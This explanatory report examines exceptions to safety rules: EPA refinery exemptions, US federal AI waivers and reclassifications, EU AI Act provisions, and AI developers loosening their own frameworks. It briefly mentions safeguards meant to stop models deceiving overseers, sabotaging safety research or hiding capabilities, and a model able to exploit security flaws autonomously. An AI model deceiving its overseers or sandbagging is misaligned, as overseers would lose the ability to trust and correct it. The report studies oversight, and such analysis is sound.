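Public comment did not prevent a serious mistake either. In December 2021 the EPA published its plan to refuse every pending application and invited comments. It then denied 105 applications. The D.C. Circuit threw out those denials in 2024 because the EPA had not shown that each refinery recovered the cost of its credits. Publishing the reasoning let anyone see the flaw, but even without publication, the refused refineries would have received the reasons and sued.

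The running total has a clearer use. Since 2020 the EPA has forecast how much fuel it will exempt and raised the requirement for everyone else to compensate. According to EPA (2026), the agency expected to exempt 990 million credits for 2025 but exempted 1.76 billion. It said it would propose adding the whole difference to the requirements for 2026 and 2027. Other refineries can see from these figures how much of the burden is moving to them.

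A published total is only useful if readers know what it includes. GAO reported that the EPA granted about half the applications for 2013 to 2015, while the judge in the records case put the figure at around 25 percent. The figures probably differ because refineries filed a batch of late applications for those years in 2020. GAO left them out, but the EPA's online totals probably included them.

### What the Administrative Conference recommends

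The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal agency that recommends better procedures to other agencies, which do not have to follow them. In December 2017, while the EPA was still keeping its refinery decisions secret, ACUS adopted Recommendation 2017-7, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*. It advised agencies to set standards and procedures for exceptions and make them public where practicable. It also advised them to treat similar applicants alike and announce how long each exception lasts, even if the period is indefinite.

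The Conference also wants agencies to write down their reasons for each decision and publish them as far as practicability, privacy and similar concerns allow. It suggests explaining some representative cases so that applicants can see what is likely to qualify. It is more cautious about public comment, saying that agencies should "consider" inviting comments before they set the standards and again before they grant an individual exception. This wording lets agencies act quickly in urgent cases, such as replacing a broken flood-warning model, but it also lets an agency skip public comment because it would rather not hear from the public.

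When an agency has approved "a large number of similar" exceptions, the Conference advises it to consider revising the rule. If the agency lacks the power to do that, the Conference advises Congress to consider changing the law. The Conference doesn't define "a large number", but a regulator could set its own trigger, like the EPA's 15-state threshold for special local pesticide uses. The refinery exemptions are frequent enough to justify a review, but outsiders will find it hard to argue for a particular change because the scores are confidential. Congress would have to make some of the changes, since it wrote the size limit and the hardship test into the statute.

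The recommendation does not cover publishing a running total, the covered population or the decisions that place cases outside a rule. An agency could follow it fully, and outsiders still could not tell whether exceptions are few because the rule is being followed or because cases have been reclassified as outside it.

### When publicity does harm

Publishing exceptions may encourage others to ask for them. A refinery, a law firm and a biofuel group told GAO that the larger number of exemptions for 2016 led more refineries to apply in later years. But most of that growth came before the EPA had published even its totals, so refineries evidently heard about the exemptions within the industry. Secrecy hid the exemptions from opponents more than from applicants. A new applicant with the same good reason as an earlier one should get the same answer, and published reasons make it easier to refuse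 applicants who lack such a reason.

Trade secrets deserve more protection. A competitor could use a refinery's costs and debts to undercut it, and disclosure would embarrass a refused applicant that got no relief. A regulator can publish redacted reasons, provided they still contain enough to be useful, along with complete counts of grants, denials and ineligible applications. The EPA could publish whether each refinery passed the threshold on each part of the score, which would explain most results without revealing the refinery's accounts.

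Secrecy has commercial costs too. The EPA said in August 2026 that misleading reports about exemptions had caused credit prices to move sharply, and that it was worried about trading on inside information. Its remedy is to release the decisions and the market data to everyone at the same time.

Security is a reason to delay publishing an exception. If an AI developer has to disclose that it postponed a test of the system protecting its model weights, attackers will learn where to try. The disclosure could wait until the developer finishes the test, but it also needs a final date, or an unfinished test would keep the exception secret indefinitely. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Back to Drawing Board for Renewable Fuel Rule Exemptions* (2024) reported that the D.C. Circuit did something similar with its 2024 refinery ruling, issuing the opinion under seal and giving the parties ten days to explain why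 it should stay sealed.

If a regulator can never publish its reasons, an independent body can read them in private. The judge in the records case did this for the refineries' secrecy claims, and GAO did it for the exemptions themselves. Such reviewers can find faults that redacted documents would hide, but GAO was slow and could not compel anyone to act. Biodiesel Magazine's *Biofuel groups call GAO report on SREs shoddy, obsolete* reports that members of Congress asked for the audit in the summer of 2019, and that one association called the result "obsolete on arrival" when it appeared in November 2022. By then the EPA had stopped using the scores that GAO criticised. The EPA resumed using them in 2025, and a year later the Department of Energy was still reviewing how it used the method. Such a reviewer would be more useful if it examined a sample every year and the regulator had to answer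 its findings in public.

The most serious objection to publicizing waivers is that it can push officials and applicants towards quiet reclassification. In the earlier hypothetical, 100 owners have compliance costs that run from 1 to 100 units. If a waiver costs 25 and reclassification costs 30, then 25 owners comply and 75 seek waivers. If a new duty to publish waivers adds 10 units of embarrassment and paperwork, a waiver costs 35, so 30 owners comply, 70 reclassify and nobody seeks a waiver. The duty has produced five more compliant systems, but the other 70 are no longer visible as exceptions.

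If the regulator also has to publish reclassifications, and this adds another 10 units, that brings reclassification to 40. Then 35 owners comply, 65 seek waivers and nobody reclassifies. Federal agencies have to publish summaries of their AI waivers, so they should give the same publicity to decisions that a system is not high-impact. Publishing every trivial classification would make the important ones hard to find, but an agency could publish a full count and give reasons for the close cases, including any system it previously treated as covered.

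## What exceptions do governments allow to AI safety rules, and what do the counts show?

US federal agencies must publish a summary of every AI waiver they grant and every decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact. In April 2026, the government's inventory of AI uses listed 110 that agencies had decided were not high-impact despite the presumption. Reporters who checked agencies' inventories that month described only one waiver.

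### How the federal rule works

Both duties come from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum that required ICE to test Mobile Fortify. Officials call it M-25-21. An agency first decides whether a use of AI is high-impact. A use qualifies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that can affect interests such as rights, safety, privacy, critical infrastructure, the government's strategic assets, or access to housing, jobs or critical public services. A use can still be high-impact if a person checks the output.

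The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, matching faces for the police, deciding benefit claims and screening job applicants. An official who believes that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The presumption is limited because the list covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. It therefore does not help settle most disputes, which are about whether the AI serves as such a basis.

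Each high-impact use requires seven practices: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

A chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system on grounds of overall risk or critical operations. The officer must base the decision on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, and cannot delegate it. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and certify every year that it is still valid. M-25-21 sets no end date for waivers and does not require new evidence for the yearly certification, so it is less than a full recertification.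 The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* told agencies to post a summary of each waiver, with its justification, by 3 April 2026. If a use is secret, the agency must still publish how many such uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each. An agency without waivers has to say so. The Pentagon must publish its waivers but not an inventory of its AI uses, so even a complete list of its waivers would not show what share of its AI uses have one.

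### What changed from the 2024 rule

M-25-21 replaced *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a Biden administration memorandum known as M-24-10. The two memoranda allow waivers on identical grounds and differ mainly in how an agency can decide that the rules don't cover a use.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
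| Who can rule out a presumed use | Only the chief AI officer | An "appropriate agency official" |
| Evidence needed to rule it out | A risk assessment of the system in its setting | Written documentation |
| When OMB hears that an agency has ruled it out | Within 30 days | On request |
| Yearly check | Waivers and rulings | Waivers only |
| Who can grant a waiver | Only the chief AI officer | Only the chief AI officer |
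| Extra time to comply | Up to one year, from OMB | None |
| Pilot programmes | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified |

Ruling a use out has therefore become easier, while a waiver takes as much work as before. In the earlier model of 100 owners, this would mean reducing the effort of reclassification while leaving the effort of a waiver at 60, so fewer cases would be counted as waivers. OMB also narrowed the presumption, which in 2024 covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The AI's output must now be a principal basis for the outcome, which is harder to establish.

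The extensions that M-25-21 dropped were well designed in some respects. An agency had to ask OMB for one, explain why it could not comply, describe the safeguards it already had and submit a plan for meeting the remaining requirements. OMB said in advance that it would not renew any extension. MeriTalk's *Feds double AI use cases in 2024 to 1700* reported that 206 of the 227 uses that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety received extensions, or about 91 percent as of December 2024. Agencies later added to the inventory, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 351 such uses for 2024. If none of the added uses had an extension, the share would be about 59 percent.

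OMB issued M-25-21 about eight months before the last extensions would have run out and gave every agency a new deadline of April 2026, so nobody found out whether it would have enforced the one-year limit.

### What the 2025 inventory shows

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They labelled 445 of these, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact. They presumed another 110 to be high-impact but judged that they were not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) confirms that the 445 do not include these 110. Agencies therefore ruled out 19.8 percent of the combined 555 uses.

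That percentage does not show how many of the 110 decisions were wrong, and it leaves out uses that agencies never acknowledged as presumed high-impact. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) plans a tool that would read scholarship essays from future nurses and "do the first cut at scoring". FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* found that HHS had not listed the tool even as presumed high-impact, although the department had labelled it as affecting rights or safety the year before.

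Agencies differ widely in how often they apply the label:

| Agency | Uses labelled high-impact in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59 percent |
| Justice | 36 percent |
| Homeland Security | 23 percent |
| Health and Human Services | 2 of nearly 450 |
| NASA | 1 of 425 |

Some of this has an innocent explanation. NASA reported 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. It told FedScoop that the increase came from including research it had not previously reported, and that most of its AI systems are still in the research or discovery phases. Research tools are seldom used to make decisions about people. NASA's entries also lower the government-wide share of high-impact uses, which fell from 16.5 percent in 2024 to 12.3 percent in 2025. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9 percent, so its research accounts for more than a third of the fall.

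HHS's low share of high-impact uses is harder to explain. A lower share than at Veterans Affairs is to be expected, because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while HHS mostly funds, regulates and studies health care. But HHS listed 89 health and medical uses, according to Brookings, and neither of its two high-impact uses is medical. HHS ruled out 13 of the uses it had presumed to be high-impact and kept two, so it ruled out a far higher proportion than the government as a whole did. It did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it made these decisions.

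Agencies usually argue that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. HHS said this about a tool used on notices about children separated from their parents, because the tool only extracts "key data points". That may be right if a caseworker reads the notice anyway. It is less convincing if the caseworker relies on the extract, because a detail the tool misses could affect what happens to the child.

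Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would cover many harmless tools, such as a search engine that an official uses while writing a decision, so it would need lighter duties for minor uses. OMB's current test uses the phrase "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have several, but Brookings describes the test as "the principal basis". An agency that reads it that way could exclude any tool whose output an official weighs alongside something equally important.

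Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had given the stricter label in 2024, 175 kept it and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Some of the 32 help to sort threats reported to FBI field offices. Only eight uses gained the label. About 15 percent of the labeled uses lost the label, while at most 1 percent of the others gained it. If agencies were only correcting random mistakes, more uses should have gained the label, because the unlabeled group was much larger. But the narrower presumption would also lead agencies to remove labels, even if every official applied it honestly.

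### Labels that changed around the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies in April 2026 and compared their updated inventories with the earlier ones. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed high-impact uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to development or retired them. Every change to an existing label that FedScoop described removed a use from the rule. The Labor Department, which had not labelled its uses before, marked one as high-impact.

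The timing suggests that the deadline prompted these decisions, but they may still have been correct. The two Energy uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An assistant that drafts emails is unlikely to be a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, so the original label may have been wrong. OMB had also told agencies to retire systems that could not meet the requirements.

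Homeland Security updated its inventory only in July, and some of its changes are more troubling. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity-checking tool for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted what it had published about the safeguards. The department did explain its decision on a visa database, calling it an advanced search function, although officers use its facial recognition to detect fraud. But the department also moved one airport screening tool into the high-impact category.

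ICE used a different route for a tool that records and analyses number plates. The department had said the tool became operational in September 2025, but in July it reclassified the tool as a pilot without explanation. OMB exempts small, certified pilots, so reclassification can free a tool from the rule without a waiver, even if the tool keeps its high-impact label. An auditor should count these reclassifications too, and check whether ICE had reduced the number of officers using the tool.

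### The waivers that agencies published

For its late 2025 article *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, FedScoop found 20 agencies' plans for complying with M-25-21. Seventeen of the plans discussed a waiver process, and none of the 20 reported granting a waiver. The Labor Department, Veterans Affairs, the Export-Import Bank and the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., said they had found no AI use that needed one.

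By April 2026, FedScoop had found a waiver at the Department of Energy for an AI tool that Los Alamos National Laboratory uses to search documents for lessons learned. The department said its chief AI officer had waived the independent review and told OMB. But the same entry classifies the tool as not high-impact, in which case the independent review was not required. Officials may have granted the waiver before they settled the classification, or filled in the form incorrectly. FedScoop did not describe a waiver for any use that an agency still classified as high-impact.

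The true number could be higher. Most inventories did not mention waivers, although an agency with none is supposed to say so. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates when FedScoop wrote. Counting this missing data as zero waivers would suggest better compliance with the rule than anyone has established.

Among agencies reporting no waivers, Veterans Affairs comes closest to having a count that can support an estimate of the waiver rate. It said in its 2025 plan that no AI use had needed a waiver, and in April 2026 it had 90 deployed high-impact uses. If it still had no waivers by then, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its waiver rate at about 3 percent. That rule assumes independent cases, though, and these are not really independent because one official decides all of the department's waivers.

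Real compliance, one of the four explanations for a low count, partly explains this one. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 uses, and Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Both agencies were reporting on themselves, so an inspector would still need to see the tests to confirm compliance.

Some agencies also seem to have missed the requirements without seeking a waiver. Two weeks after the deadline, NASA's only high-impact use still had no independent review, and EPA's only deployed one had not met every requirement. Brookings found that in the inventories published in January, more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some of those gaps were probably missing paperwork, but agencies seem unlikely to have closed nearly all of them in three months.

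Most of the plans described a waiver procedure, and one chief AI officer used it, but waivers were less attractive than the alternatives. Agencies had obtained at least 206 extensions when OMB offered extra time, so many of them had wanted relief. A year later they could finish the work, reclassify the use, call it a pilot or miss the deadline, and the last three took less effort than a waiver.

The evidence on reclassification would be easy to improve. There are only 110 files, so a team from outside the agencies could read them all and ask the officials who use each tool how often they depart from its output. The team should also sample uses that agencies never listed as presumed high-impact, because the 110 files would not include the nursing scholarship tool.

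### One classification for every hiring tool

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sent its advice on hiring tools to the whole government in August 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Kupor (2026), listed four uses as generally not high-impact: supporting the evaluation of applicants, drafting job announcements, checking files before a final offer, and analysing past hiring in aggregate. OPM consulted OMB, but each agency must still make and document its own decision. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM's chief information officer explained that some agencies had been "overly cautious".

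OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the evidence, the decision is based on the official's own judgment rather than the AI's output. OPM counts a use as high-impact if officials in practice approve whatever the tool recommends, even if the procedure calls for a review. An official who uses AI to screen résumés must consider the whole application and be able to reach the same result from the original documents. Even a tool that scores and ranks candidates can fall outside the rule if the official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers.

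This condition is in tension with the government's reason for using the tool, which is to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. Officials who read every application in full will save little time by also having a summary, so those who save a lot of time have probably not read them in full. Auditors could measure how long officials spend on each file and how often they reject the tool's recommendation. Few rejections could also mean that the tool is very accurate, so auditors should plant some wrong recommendations and see whether officials catch them.

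Setting the classification centrally makes agencies with the same tool more likely to treat it alike, and it lets critics examine one published argument instead of dozens of two-sentence explanations. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Alder that the clear instructions were generally a positive step, though he worried about the treatment of tools that assess individual applicants. If OPM is wrong about those tools, every agency that follows its advice will make the same mistake.

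OPM also supplied a model waiver request that is better than OMB requires. It has spaces for the compensating measures that will remain in place and for how long the waiver should last, neither of which M-25-21 requires.

### A waiver that can lift a prohibition

Homeland Security has given its chief AI officer a much broader power to waive rules. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that a directive in force since September lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer can grant waivers without independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices and without notifying Congress or the public, and that the waivers have no expiry date. By contrast,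 the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the department should still have to report and publish any waiver of OMB's seven practices. Those duties may not cover waivers of the department's own bans. If they don't, the department could waive a ban on surveillance and the waiver would not appear in the public count.

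### Emergency use and self-assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds companies as well as public bodies. Before a company can sell a "high-risk" system, such as one for hiring, credit scoring or policing, it must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a national regulator authorise a particular system for a limited period while the company completes the assessment. The regulator needs an exceptional reason, such as public security or the protection of life and health.

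An untested replacement for a broken flood-warning model might qualify under Article 46, but on stricter terms than under M-25-21. A regulator decides, whereas an American agency can grant itself a waiver. The regulator must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception excuses only a delay in proving that the system is safe. The regulator must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

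In an urgent case, the police or civil protection authorities can start using a system before it is authorised, as long as they request authorisation without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. This requirement gives them less reason to invent an emergency.

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act lets companies take a listed system out of the high-risk category without anyone's permission if it poses no significant risk of harm and does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system might qualify because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. This test is stricter than OMB's, because an output can materially influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, which would probably keep many tools for ranking job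 applicants under the rule. OPM's advice could exclude the same tools in the United States.

A company that uses Article 6(3) must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and regulators can fine companies that misclassify a system to avoid the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration as an unnecessary burden, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in the 2026 amendments. Private companies must therefore still report when they place their own products outside the rule, which the American system does not require. The public will not see every entry, because systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

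The same amendments postponed the requirements for most of these high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies do not need exceptions from requirements that do not apply yet, so a count of zero under either article would mean very little.

### Autonomous weapons

M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and the Pentagon has its own rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review these weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the weapon must still pass a legal review. This division is sensible because waiting for a committee during a war could lead to deaths, while a lawyer can check a weapon's legality fairly quickly.

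The directive also exempts several categories of weapons from the senior review. One is supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming attacks, where a human might react too slowly. Another is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Software can find and suggest those targets, as long as the operator makes the choice. A weapon whose operator approves every suggestion within seconds therefore needs no waiver, because a person formally makes the decision. The same problem arises with a hiring official who approves every recommendation.

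In December 2024 Congress ordered annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Those reports would be more useful if the Pentagon also counted the weapons it has classified as semi-autonomous and tested how much choice their operators have in practice.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, and it has not become law. It would let AI companies ask the White House science office for relief from federal regulations that hinder testing or selling a product. The company would have to explain how it would control the risks, and the agency responsible for the regulation would review the request. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the science office's director, who could overrule the agency even though its staff know most about why the regulation exists.

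Each waiver would last two years, and the government could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. If officials approved 90 percent of renewals, about two-thirds of the waivers would last the full ten years. If they approved half, about one in 16 would. The ten-year limit would prevent a waiver from becoming permanent, but many AI products change so quickly that the limit would have little effect on them.

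The bill would also require reports to Congress on how often agencies waived or modified their rules, so that Congress could consider changing rules that repeatedly proved obstructive. This would help improve regulations when the waivers were well founded, but it would also give companies a reason to seek many waivers from a rule they wanted repealed. The reports should therefore include what happened to the people who used the products.

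## How do AI developers make exceptions to their own safety rules?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a document that ties the safeguards on an AI model to the harm the model could do. If a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must protect or restrict it in certain ways. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can amend the text, so it seldom needs a formal waiver.

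### Who can change or depart from a framework

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body of trustees. Anthropic must publish the new text and a log of the changes by the day they take effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

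Anthropic can also depart from its stated practice without amending the policy. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report describing its safeguards. It must then follow that description or report any noteworthy deviation, usually in the next Risk Report. It should try hard to keep lasting deviations from significantly raising the risk, but the policy does not list acceptable grounds for a deviation, specify who approves one or limit how long it lasts. A report can omit events from the 30 days before its publication, so outsiders might not learn of a deviation for about seven months.

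Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves decisions under it and proposes changes to it. The role resembles that of a federal chief AI officer, who promotes AI and also grants waivers. Anthropic has some checks on its officer. Staff can report suspected breaches to someone else, and an outside firm reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

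OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, advises OpenAI's leadership on whether safeguards are good enough. Leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Amendments go through the same process. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify a new model.

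Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The new version raised the security standard for models that people could misuse and added a section on governance. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called that section thin and found that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability. A company with this much discretion has little need for an exception clause. If it adopts a weak safeguard, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has broken a requirement or judged that the requirement was met.

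### When a rival is less careful

All three companies have at some point reserved the right to do less on safety if their competitors do less. These clauses have become broader over time, most clearly at Anthropic.

| Date | Framework | What the company said about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | It might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading for catastrophe, after consulting governments |
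| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | It might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
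| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | It would pursue the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, without promising to adopt them alone |

OpenAI's clause drew attention because it appeared while the company was under pressure to release models quickly. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to competition. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the conditions for using the clause. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. The clause sets no date for restoring the original safeguards, even if the rival later improves its own.

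In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company had promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay a highly capable model mainly in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

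The rewrite also reversed what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the old text, the safeguards applied unless a rival's conduct justified lowering them. The strictest promises now apply only if Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals, but companies reveal little about their security or unreleased models. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause in other circumstances.

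Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This argument is plausible, but any company in a race can use it at any time, so the procedure for using it matters. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must describe how Anthropic's safeguards compare with its rivals' and what the company has done to encourage regulation.

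A company can add risk by relaxing its safeguards even if a rival's model is still more dangerous. Suppose a group trying to build a weapon has a 30 percent chance of succeeding with the rival's poorly protected model and a 2 percent chance with the company's well-protected one. If the two chances are independent, a group that tries both has a 31.4 percent chance. If the company then relaxes its safeguards and the chance with its model rises to 25 percent, the combined chance rises to 47.5 percent. But if the company's model could help only groups that would have succeeded with the rival's anyway, the combined chance would stay at 30 percent. A company that wants to relax its safeguards therefore needs evidence on how far the two models help the same people with the same steps.

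### Missed requirements that became looser requirements

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it disclosed several times it had not fully met the letter of the first version, which its updates page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of dangerous-capability tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one field, the tests were not designed to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to show that a model was still well short of a threshold.

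Anthropic judged that these lapses had added little risk, and then changed the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and it replaced the fixed margin with an informal estimate because nobody knew how to calculate the margin reliably. A test that is three days late justifies a few days' grace, but doubling the interval needs a separate argument. Anthropic did at least provide one, and it published the lapses voluntarily.

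Anthropic made a narrower change in May 2025. The security standard for its more dangerous models already did not require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May the company extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic explained that the main danger was many people misusing an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of stealing it would hardly affect that danger. This may be correct, but the company weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

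### Models that fell outside the rules

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. Anyone could already use the model, but Google told reporters that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

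Calling a product "experimental" is a poor reason to postpone its safety report, because the word describes the company's plans for the product rather than what it can do or how many people can reach it. It would be a better reason if Google had limited the experiment to a small group.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, its name for the same kind of document. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The following month, OpenAI's head of safety systems added that it offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, which OpenAI had already tested and reported on. This is a better argument than Google's because an outsider could check it. If one model is weaker than another in every dangerous respect, the stronger model's tests cover most of the risk. However, a model that is weaker overall can still be better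 at one dangerous task. OpenAI also made this comparison with o3 only after critics had asked for an explanation.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the system card, OpenAI treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the first of its models to be classified that way, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the classification should have triggered. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

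OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model with High cybersecurity capability can also work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, and that the Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company had explained this interpretation in the model's safety report.

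OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot pursue a plan for long is less able to sabotage anything. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous clause itself, and it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the document that announced the release. The Food and Drug Administration similarly found that two dyes gave rats cancer but did not "induce cancer". OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by amending the clause before the launch. The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model, and that companies grade themselves against standards they wrote.

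OpenAI has also been willing, at least once, to apply a classification that required stronger safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" capability, its highest level, in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the classification, the first time OpenAI had put any model at that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Between the two publications, however, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework.

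### Did Mythos 5.2 cross the biology threshold?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

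*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of scientists used the model on difficult research problems, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders scored none of the teams' reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model evidently saved a lot of labour, but it overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited literature that was only loosely relevant.

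Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to explain what score would have reached it. Each model does slightly better than the last, and Mowshowitz doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden jump. MCNAIR's review of the previous model found that Anthropic based most of its determination on exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to provide expert judgment. Such exercises are slow and small, and their results depend partly on how well the participants use the model.

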